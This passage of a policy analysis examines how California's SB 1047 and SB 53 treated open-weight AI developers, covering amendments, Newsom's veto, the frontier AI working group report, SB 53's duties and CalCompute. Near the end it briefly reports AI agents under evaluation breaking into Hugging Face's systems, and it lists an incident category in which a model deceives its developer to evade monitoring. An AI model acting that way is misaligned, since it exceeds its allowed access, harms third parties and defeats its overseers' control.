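Abolishing the Division eliminated some of its functions. Calvin explains that three of its tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The June text had also required the Division to review developers' certifications every year, publish summaries of its findings, advise the Attorney General about violations and publish anonymized reports of safety incidents. Under the final bill, compliance statements and incident reports went straight to the Attorney General's office, which had lawyers but no dedicated technical staff for the job and no duty to publish the incident reports.

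Losing those reports would have mattered to open-weight users in particular. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw without telling anyone, but people running downloaded copies need to hear about it.

The August amendments required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions. Earlier versions of the bill had required developers to submit them only to the Division. Outside researchers could have used the published versions to check whether an open-weight developer had tested altered copies of its model, and those checks might have been more useful than a review by a small new office.

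Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Division still existed "in all but name", because the agency and the board could issue guidelines that would in practice become rules. He had a point about guidance, since courts might well have asked why a developer ignored it even though it was not binding. But the description doesn't fit the Division's other work, which no other body took over.

The sponsors probably gave up less by removing the perjury clause. Calvin noted that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies still applied, so executives could not lie freely. Without the frightening word "perjury," though, the people who signed might have taken less care.

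The new limit on civil penalties was a larger concession. Before August, the state could have fined a developer for skipping its tests even if nothing went wrong. Afterward, in such cases, it could only seek an injunction unless there was an imminent threat. An injunction can require a company to comply in future but does not punish past violations. This limit matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because an order to test properly does little once the untested weights are public.

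The maximum penalty also shrank between June and the final text. The committee's version capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor. The final bill capped it at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The model in the earlier example used $139 million of computing power. If data, experiments and failed runs brought its development cost to three times that amount, the maximum would have fallen from about $42 million to about $14 million.

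The amendments also changed the audit rules, which drew less attention. In June the committee wanted developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill instead required annual audits from 2026, with no certificate needed before release. This was arguably an improvement for hosted models, since audits began two years earlier and developers could still fix the problems auditors found. For an open-weight model, the first audit could have come months after publication, too late to affect copies already downloaded. The state thus gave up an independent check at the only point when it could have prevented an irreversible release, and left that judgment to the developer, under the threat of damages.

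Losing the deletion remedy mattered least, since courts kept broad powers and no order could have erased published copies. Anthropic had proposed replacing it with "full securing", under which a company would delete all but a few heavily protected copies of the weights. That proposal also makes sense only for weights that are still private.

### Who changed position

Anthropic changed its position the most. In July it did not support the bill. On 21 August it told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, although Anthropic was not certain. It did not formally endorse the bill. Anthropic also thought the bill's supporters had caused some of the opposition by paying too little attention, until very late, to the burdens on people who posed no risk.

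Members of Congress softened their tone but still wanted the bill defeated. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom against it on 15 August. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the bill's author had made "great improvements", and praised the public reporting. They remained opposed partly because they thought the bill would encourage developers to keep capable models closed. They also argued that someone could publish a dangerous derivative in another state and let Californians download it. That is true of a stranger's derivative, though Wiener had already answered the point for developers that do business in California.

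Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill after the August amendments, which Martin Casado, one of its partners, called "window dressing", according to SC Media. IAPP still counted Meta among the bill's main opponents after the legislature passed it. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with Hugging Face among its founding members, said that the concerns it had raised in May "remain" and favored a veto. Its short statement cited burdens on open-source development but did not mention any amendment.

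No major open-weight developer or open-source organization appears to have switched to supporting SB 1047. The closest exception is Elon Musk, whose company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024. He endorsed the bill in late August but presented this as consistent with his long-held belief in regulating AI, not as a response to the amendments. The committee's June list recorded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that is sympathetic to open source but does not develop models, as "support if amended".

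Some opponents had objections that no amendment could have met. OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government, and Lofgren and Eshoo agreed. In June the California Chamber of Commerce credited Wiener with "important steps" on open source but remained opposed, and on 23 August it wrote in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Ball had hoped for a compromise and thought Anthropic's proposals sensible, but he admitted he was disappointed partly at having to face *any* compromise on a bill he had always considered fundamentally flawed.

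Wiener had told KQED that he did not want "a symbolic bill" and would refuse amendments that made it weak. Some supporters thought it had become weaker anyway. Mowshowitz had described it that way in the title of his post on the June changes, and Brookings thought the move to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous. Others presented its modesty as a strength. Consumer Watchdog assured readers that the bill set no limit on computing power, would not subject open-source models to an emergency shutdown and would not send developers to jail. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener called the bill "light touch", while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, praised the approach and wanted "legislation with real teeth".

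Supporters and critics were describing different parts of the same text. The August amendments reduced the state's enforcement powers, but Wiener never offered to drop the rule against unreasonably risky releases, which mattered most to open-weight developers.

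## The veto and the place of open source in it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline to sign or veto it, and explained why in a message to the State Senate.

### The argument of the veto message

Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers had to adopt safety protocols. He also thought the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. His objection was to how SB 1047 chose what to regulate:

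1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security".
2. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally dangerous, or more so.
3. The bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
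4. Regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", roughly a study of where AI's capabilities are heading, and the bill did not.

Newsom did not mention open source or open weights in the message. He also did not discuss the shutdown clause or the bill's treatment of modified copies, which open-source critics had attacked for months. He wrote only that the bill might curtail innovation.

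### The remark of 17 September

Newsom had raised open source in public twelve days earlier, in an interview with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at a Salesforce conference. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024), the best first-hand report, quoted him on the bill's possible "chilling effect...on the open source community", to which he added, "I'm processing that." Fortune (2024) printed a longer quotation from the news site TechCrunch that included "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". The wording differs slightly, but there is little doubt about what he meant. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) left out open source and reported that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

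Newsom was repeating the deterrence argument, not claiming that the bill banned open models. The Chronicle connected his remark to a complaint from Meta and start-ups that they might stop building AI, or leave California, if they were liable for what their programs did when other people used them.

The remark shows that Newsom knew the open-source argument and took it seriously, but it doesn't show that the argument decided the veto, and his later silence doesn't show that he had dismissed it. An *Open Letter* asking him for a veto warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to him that it could hinder the use of open models. He may have considered open source part of the "innovation" he wanted to protect, or he may have preferred a public reason that would also appeal to people worried about safety.

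Other factors may have influenced Newsom. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The newspaper reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall, and that Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. His aides denied that he was slow to regulate, and that year he had signed a children's social media bill that the industry opposed. This evidence is compatible with a veto for the reasons he gave, for the sake of open source, or for the sake of the industry in general.

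### Regulating smaller models would affect more open-weight developers

Newsom was right that the bill left a gap. The gap came partly from the June amendments, which dropped the comparable-performance test after start-ups and open-source critics complained. He was therefore criticizing the bill partly for a concession to some of the people who wanted him to veto it.

The bill's omission of small models was a reason to widen it or pass a second one. The veto left both large and small models without these rules. A partial rule is worse than none only if it leads people to neglect the dangers it leaves out, and Newsom offered no evidence that this would happen. He faulted the bill for lacking an empirical basis, but he also offered no evidence about small models, and his statement that they "may emerge" as dangerous was a forecast.

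One way to cover smaller models is to lower the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered Llama 3.1-405B but none of the five open-weight models in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates. Covering all five would take a threshold of about 4×10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the earlier example, that much compute costs less than $6 million, which many more companies can afford.

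The other way is to regulate models according to the danger they pose, which is closer to what Newsom wrote. Some open-weight models would benefit from such a rule. OpenAI found that even a deliberately altered gpt-oss-120b added little danger, so that model might avoid the heavier duties. But a model has to be tested to find out how dangerous it is, and the developer would probably have to do it. OpenAI can afford such testing more easily than a university group that wants to publish a small model for biology. If the state required these tests, the rule would cover many open-weight developers whom SB 1047 left alone.

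Newsom's third point would have helped open-weight developers. If the rules depend on where people use a model, most duties fall on the organization using it, such as a bank or hospital, and few on the publisher of the weights. Howard and Ng had argued for something similar. But such rules do little to stop deliberate misuse of the small, dangerous models in Newsom's second point, so a state that took that point seriously would probably have to regulate the developers of those models too.

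Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" was only partly fair. The bill did apply to a covered model even if people used it only to summarize email. But the developer had to write a protocol and run tests for the model, not for each use, and a developer that publishes weights cannot limit people to harmless uses. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the rule against unreasonably risky releases, which demanded much more than paperwork.

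### Wiener, Ng and Meta

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback. He said Newsom's criticisms amounted to saying "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement is better evidence against the charge of ignorance than against the charge that nobody had studied where the technology was heading. Wiener also said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to change the bill. This complaint was fair, since the bill had relied on model size from the start.

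According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, though this would have been unusual. The Senate had passed the final bill with more than two-thirds of the vote, but the Assembly had given it 48 of 80 votes, six short of two-thirds.

Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He thought open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realized, and repeated that governments should regulate applications, not technology. He quoted Newsom's sentence about empirical analysis with approval but left out the one about smaller models, the part of the message with the most worrying implications for the developers he was defending.

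Meta's reaction is harder to find. The Los Angeles Times named the company among the bill's opponents but quoted no response from it. Ng thanked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for defending open research. He also thanked Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, and Fei-Fei Li, who he said had "connected with politicians".

### Newsom's expert group

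On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other scholars to help California design better rules. The other two were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) describes their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks.

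Li was an awkward choice for anyone who wanted a neutral group. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, noted that she had vocally opposed SB 1047 and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. But the group did not produce a report arguing against regulation. It published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released its final report on 17 June. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047.

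*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It interpreted "evidence" more broadly than Newsom seemed to in his message, counting simulations, deliberate attempts to break a system, and comparisons with the history of other industries. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, it argued, to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The report mostly summarized existing research rather than making its own forecast, and it noted that experts disagreed sharply about how fast AI would advance. Still, it found that evidence of models helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown since the March draft.

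### Openness and transparency in the report

The report devotes only one paragraph to openness. In it, Bommasani and colleagues associate open models with benefits for innovation, competition, privacy and science, but also with a greater risk of misuse. They list the governance of open and closed models among the topics outside the report's scope, though they note that many respondents had raised it. The review that followed the veto therefore did not settle the question Newsom had said he was "processing".

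The report distinguishes openness from transparency. Published weights let outsiders inspect a model, but a developer can publish them without explaining how it obtained its data or what it tested. On average, open-weight developers had disclosed more than closed ones, especially about how they built their models. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. The report mentions this exemption without recommending it for California.

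The working group's main recommendation was that companies disclose more and that outsiders be able to check what they disclose. It wanted more information about training data, safety practices, security, tests before release, and effects after release. It cited an index in which 14 major developers averaged 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects after release.

That last category is difficult for open-weight developers, who often do not know who uses their models. Bommasani and colleagues suggested collecting the information from the companies that distribute or run the models. A website such as Hugging Face could report downloads, and a hosting company could report the number of users or queries. This is a sensible answer to the problem of control, because it asks for information from whoever has it. These reports would still miss copies shared privately, and a download count does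 not show how anyone used the model.

The working group also recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents while letting users report them voluntarily. SB 1047 required reports only about model copies the developer controlled. Under the working group's system, someone running a downloaded copy could report a problem that the developer could not see.

### Thresholds in the report

Bommasani and colleagues compared four ways of deciding whom a law should cover. The last column of the table shows how their analysis applies to open-weight developers.

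| Basis of the threshold | Working group's view | Likely effect on open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer, such as its number of employees | Generally undesirable | Exempts small laboratories, even those with powerful models |
| Cost or training compute | Compute is useful as a first filter, but not alone | Exempts strong models that are cheap to train |
| Results of risk tests | Promising, but experts must agree on which tests to trust | Could cover dangerous models of any size |
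| Effects after release, such as number of users | Promising, but hard to measure | Requires data that the developer may not have |

This supports Newsom's objection to relying on size. The working group's example of a small company with an influential and potentially risky model was DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. A rule that addressed his objection by including such companies would also cover some leading open-weight developers.

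The group also distrusted training compute because a count of training FLOP leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions, which developers had begun to increase to improve results.

The proposal to use compute as a first filter only partly addresses the veto, because a state that looks closely only at models above a compute threshold still misses the small, specialized ones Newsom warned about. The European law described in the report presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, but regulators can also consider other measures, and a scientific panel can alert them to a smaller model. Under a similar rule, most small developers could publish without extensive testing unless someone had a specific reason for concern. They would have less certainty in advance, though, which the working group also considered important.

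The working group said little about modified models. In a footnote, it called dealing with them "essential for ensuring proportionality" and suggested that legislators might want different duties for the original developer and for someone who later modifies the model, but it did not propose where to draw the line between the two.

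## What SB 53 asks of open-weight developers

The working group had recommended disclosure, and SB 53 mostly requires documents. A developer can write these even if it doesn't control copies of its model. The law has no exemption for open-weight models, and it lets developers decide whether to publish weights.

### From a statement of intent to a disclosure law

The bill that Wiener introduced in January 2025 only stated the legislature's intent to create safeguards for frontier models and imposed no duties, according to digests on CalMatters. Drafts later that spring added whistleblower protections and CalCompute.

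The main change to SB 53 came in July, when Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented the new text as a disclosure rule for the biggest AI companies. The text required a safety protocol written "in specific detail" and a report with each new model. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to explain publicly why it was going ahead, which for an open-weight developer would have meant justifying a release it could not reverse.

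Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require yearly outside audits from 2030. Developers would also have to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Penalties ranged from $10,000 for a harmless mistake to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger.

The 5 September version dropped the audits, the threshold reports and the duty to justify a dangerous release, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's September analysis also describes the changes as a response to opponents.

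The same rewrite removed one accommodation for open weights. The July version of the bill required developers to describe how they would monitor and respond to incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The enacted law requires a description of incident response without that limit, though it is a much lighter law overall.

### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

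| Subject | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, security and shutdown capability | No separate duties, though a large developer needs a published framework |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Safety plan | Protocol with tests, including for modified versions | Large developers describe their own approach and follow it |
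| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Modified copies | Testing, safeguards and traceability | No specific duties |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for copies the developer controls | Within 15 days, with no stated limit to controlled copies |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
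| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Damages for harm | The Attorney General could seek them | No such provision |

The most important change for open-weight developers is that SB 53 has no rule against unreasonably risky releases. A company could conclude that its model would help people make biological weapons, report this truthfully and publish the weights anyway without violating SB 53, unless its own framework ruled out the release. It could still face negligence claims, because the law preserves existing duties and remedies.

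The framework is therefore the only part of SB 53 that can stop a large developer from publishing. It must cover how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and reviews its safeguards before deployment. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself. A company that promises to withhold any model that fails a test after hostile fine-tuning has to keep that promise, but promising only to "consider" such tests leaves it much more freedom, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

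Developers can also change their promises. If a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define the term. On the text alone, a company could loosen its rule on open release, publish the weights the next day and disclose the new rule four weeks later. Public criticism might still persuade the company to withdraw a hosted model, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

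The framework must also describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. Because the requirement is limited to unreleased weights, open-weight developers must explain how they secure a model's weights before publication, but not after, when anyone can download them.

### Publishing weights counts as deployment

Under SB 53, as under New York's amended law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, copy or modify the model. Putting the weights on a public website plainly qualifies, so the developer must provide its transparency report at that point, even if it never runs the model for customers. The definition does not make Howard's distinction between releasing a model and deploying it.

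The one exception is that giving someone a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. A company can therefore send the weights to an outside testing group before release without publishing a report.

Research licenses are a harder case. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and someone leaked the files within about a week. A developer that did the same with a frontier model could argue that the researchers were evaluating it. The argument would be weaker if they mainly wanted to build other things with it, and very weak for a download open to everyone. A leak alone would not be a reportable incident, because the final law counts unauthorized access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. The July draft had counted any unauthorized access.

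### People who modify a published model

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's "covered model derivative". It defines a frontier developer by whether a person has trained a frontier model and how much compute "the person has used" to do so. A start-up that uses 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a downloaded model is not a frontier developer, even if the original training run took more than 10^26 FLOP.

SB 1047 would have treated the large firm in the earlier fine-tuning example as a developer, but SB 53 imposes no duties on it unless it has trained its own frontier model.

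This wording leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another trains it further with another 9×10^25 FLOP. The resulting model has been trained with 1.8×10^26 FLOP in total, so it is arguably a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 FLOP, so the model has no frontier developer. Open-weight release makes this easy, because the second company does not need the first one's cooperation.

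SB 53 is less clear about the original developer's obligations for versions made by other people. It requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. If an unaffiliated person publishes a modified copy, that person is deploying it, so the original developer presumably does not have to publish another report. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a clause explicitly excluding models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the legislature did not add one.

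### An incident in somebody else's copy

The missing clause matters most for incident reports. A frontier developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law does not specify whether these include copies on other people's computers.

SB 53's reporting requirements probably cover copies of a model that the developer doesn't control. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a developer's deployment of a model materially contributes to the harm, and publishing weights is deployment. If the drafters had wanted to limit reports to controlled copies, they could have reused the words from SB 1047 or from their own July draft. It is less clear whether the requirements cover a heavily retrained copy, which at some point stops being the original developer's model in any ordinary sense.

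The 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not require it to monitor downloaded copies. The trade groups therefore overstated the difficulty when they warned in July that incident reports would be "infeasible for a developer who does not control the AI system". A developer does not break the reporting rule if it never hears of an attack. If it learns of one from the police or the news, it can send a short description and amend it later. If it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

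On this reading, SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 and closes much of the reporting gap that Mowshowitz complained about.

Few events would qualify, however. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and they apply to a downloaded copy as follows:

| Incident | Could it involve a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of weights that causes death or injury | Rarely, because the license usually permits access and modification |
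| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes; this is the main case |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Possibly, though the law does not specify whose control |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring | Hardly ever, because the developer is not monitoring the copy |

Harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A human hacker who directs a downloaded model at every step might do enormous damage without causing a reportable incident.

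SB 53's exclusion for public information is narrower than SB 1047's in one respect, because it applies only if the information is accessible in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot rely on a smaller open-weight model that gives the same answers, as it could have under SB 1047, and has to point to another source, such as a book, paper or website.

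People who run downloaded copies can report incidents too, as the working group had recommended, but the Office of Emergency Services need not review their reports. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year for the governor and legislature. Users are unlikely to learn from it that a particular model on their own servers has a flaw.

### What a small frontier developer owes

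The revenue test determines how much of this a developer has to do. A frontier developer with no more than $500 million in annual revenue has four main duties:

- publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- refrain from silencing or punishing the covered employees who raise concerns, and tell them their rights.

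The basic report is very short. It gives the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Open-weight developers usually put most of this in a model card, the description that accompanies a download, and the law accepts a model card as the report. Users who find a dangerous flaw can use the contact details to write to the developer, which may then "discover" an incident.

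Under the statute, only large developers have to summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The Future of Privacy Forum wrongly describes this as a duty of all frontier developers. Large developers must also publish a framework, provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from using their models internally.

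SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that publishes weights without any report has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot fine it under the penalties section. The Attorney General might try California's general law against unlawful business practices, and employees can sue over retaliation. Otherwise, compliance depends largely on the small developer's willingness.

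The whistleblower rules cover more models than the reporting rules because they use the term "foundation model", which has no compute threshold, where the rest of the law uses "frontier model". Suppose a company that has trained one very large closed model is about to release a small open-weight one. It does not have to publish a transparency report for the small model, but a safety employee who reasonably believes that the release poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk can report it to the Attorney General with legal protection.

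Few people have that protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The September version removed contractors, so it does not cover an outside specialist hired to attack a company's model before publication. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but it mainly concerns reports of illegal conduct. That law is poorly suited to open release, because publishing a dangerous model may be reckless without violating any statute.

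### One release, step by step

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $139 million on compute, as in the earlier example, to train a model with just over 10^26 FLOP, and plans to publish the weights.

1. **Training begins.** The company becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. It needs a published framework from then on, since the law gives no grace period until release.
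2. **Staff use the model internally.** The company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. It protects the weights in the way its framework describes.
3. **The company decides whether to publish.** It carries out the assessments in its framework and reviews its safeguards. If the framework promises tests on a deliberately altered version, the company has to run them. If not, SB 53 does not require them.
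4. **The weights go online.** The company publishes its transparency report no later than the same moment, with summaries of its risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years.
5. **A stranger removes the model's safeguards and republishes it.** The company owes no new report. If it publishes a substantially modified version of its own, it does.
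6. **An attacker uses a downloaded copy to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people.** Assume that the model gave expert-level help that materially contributed to the deaths. Once the company learns this, it has 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if more people are in imminent danger. It cannot recall the weights, and SB 53 does not require it to try.

If the company fails to report the attack, the maximum penalty is $1 million, or about 0.7 percent of what it spent on compute. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been about $14 million for the same model. Victims could sue in either case. The company's transparency report might help them, for example by showing that the company knew of a danger and published the model anyway.

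If the company had only $80 million in revenue, the danger to the public would be the same, but the company could skip the framework, the internal-use summaries and the risk assessments. It would still have to provide the basic report in step 4 and the incident report in step 6.

### How the critics of SB 1047 responded

The committee's September list of registered positions does not include Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla, Hugging Face or EleutherAI on either side. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Andrew Ng do not appear to have campaigned against SB 53 as they had against SB 1047. Not registering or campaigning is weak evidence of approval, however, and trade groups can take positions for their members. Meta belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which joined the California Chamber of Commerce in opposing the bill unless amended.

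A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch in September 2025 that SB 53 was a step toward regulation that balanced safety with innovation. After Newsom signed it, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that the law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. But he objected to regulating how companies develop AI, and to states taking the lead on regulation.

Dean Ball changed his position most clearly. In August 2025 he wrote that the drafters of SB 53 had respected technical reality and shown restraint. He later joined the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law.

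Meta had more than $160 billion in revenue in 2024, so it bears every duty in the law, and the revenue test does not explain its milder response. The test may explain some of Andreessen Horowitz's praise, since the firm invests in start-ups. The trade groups disliked the test, arguing that the law should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, as a small company with a powerful model. So they were asking the state to cover more developers like DeepSeek while also protecting open-source developers from responsibility for modified models.

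SB 53 was better received than SB 1047 partly because its duties were narrower. The trade groups told Wiener in July that they "greatly appreciate" the bill's approach to transparency and liability compared with SB 1047. Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models, contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The largest companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

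For open-weight developers, the removal of both the release rule and the state's claim for damages probably mattered most. In the earlier calculation, a firm deciding whether to publish a model would have tolerated a 1 percent risk of disaster under ordinary negligence law and 0.4 percent under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the tolerated risk stays close to 1 percent, because a $1 million penalty adds little to a $50 billion judgment. The deterrence argument of 2024 is therefore a weak objection to SB 53.

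Some of the remaining opposition was careless. In its July letter, the Chamber of Progress attacked the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which was in SB 1047 but never in SB 53. The committee was adding a $100 million *revenue* threshold to SB 53 that month.

Meta was also moving toward closed models by the time the law took effect in January 2026, so rules on open release mattered less to it than they had in 2024. It is therefore hard to credit the bill's wording alone for the calmer debate.

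### The first year

No open-weight release is publicly known to have triggered SB 53's transparency report, because no open-weight model is known to have passed 10^26 FLOP.

Several companies that publish smaller open-weight models, including OpenAI and Google, also train very large closed ones. SB 53 applies to them because of the closed models, and their frameworks do not have to cover the open ones. The law encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving smaller models.

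Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which predates the law, shows how a company can write rules for open release. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios until safeguards had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. SB 53 requires a company to follow such promises while they remain in its framework, but the law would have allowed Meta to make weaker ones.

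The best-known accusation of a violation concerns a closed model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute was partly about what the framework's wording meant, which shows the weakness of letting companies write the promises that the state enforces. The Attorney General does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 against any open-weight developer.

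In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. The final definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also counted property damage, so it would have been more likely to cover the break-in. Under the narrower definition, a downloaded model could also do serious but nonfatal damage without anyone having to report it to the state.

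The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging inadequate safeguards. SB 53 does not penalize such carelessness unless a company also breaks its own framework or one of the disclosure rules.

Singer and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step, but they want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen independent evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. California has since adopted what the governor's office describes as the first national standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

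As of early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator are proposing a bill that would go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as an attempt to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

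## CalCompute as help for open and academic research

SB 1047 and SB 53 both placed duties on companies that could afford to train the largest models. Both bills also included a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not afford to do so. Universities produced many of the ideas behind today's AI, but only a handful of private companies can now afford to build and study the most advanced models, as Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reported.

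This made CalCompute a kind of accommodation. Critics said SB 1047 would hurt academics and small companies, and Wiener could answer that the bill put its burdens on large companies and offered smaller ones help. But CalCompute did not address the main open-weight complaint, about responsibility for downloaded copies, and it was little use to a company like Meta, which had its own chips.

### From building a cluster to planning one

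Wiener's original bill, introduced in February 2024, required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, mainly for research into the safe deployment of large models. In the final text, the legislature gave the project to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), and asked only for a plan. A 14-member consortium would write a framework for CalCompute, and GovOps had to send it to the legislature by 1 January 2026. The legislature also broadened the project's purposes to research that benefits the public and wider access to computing.

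The consortium had to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. The cluster had to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", so the state could not rely only on vouchers for commercial cloud services. CalCompute also needed staff to run the machines and to train and help users.

The secretary of GovOps would have chosen eight members of the consortium, and the leader of each legislative house would have chosen three. They could have picked academics, labor representatives, consumer advocates, ethicists, technical experts and state officials. The bill did not reserve a consortium seat for the open-source community, although it reserved one on the Board of Frontier Models.

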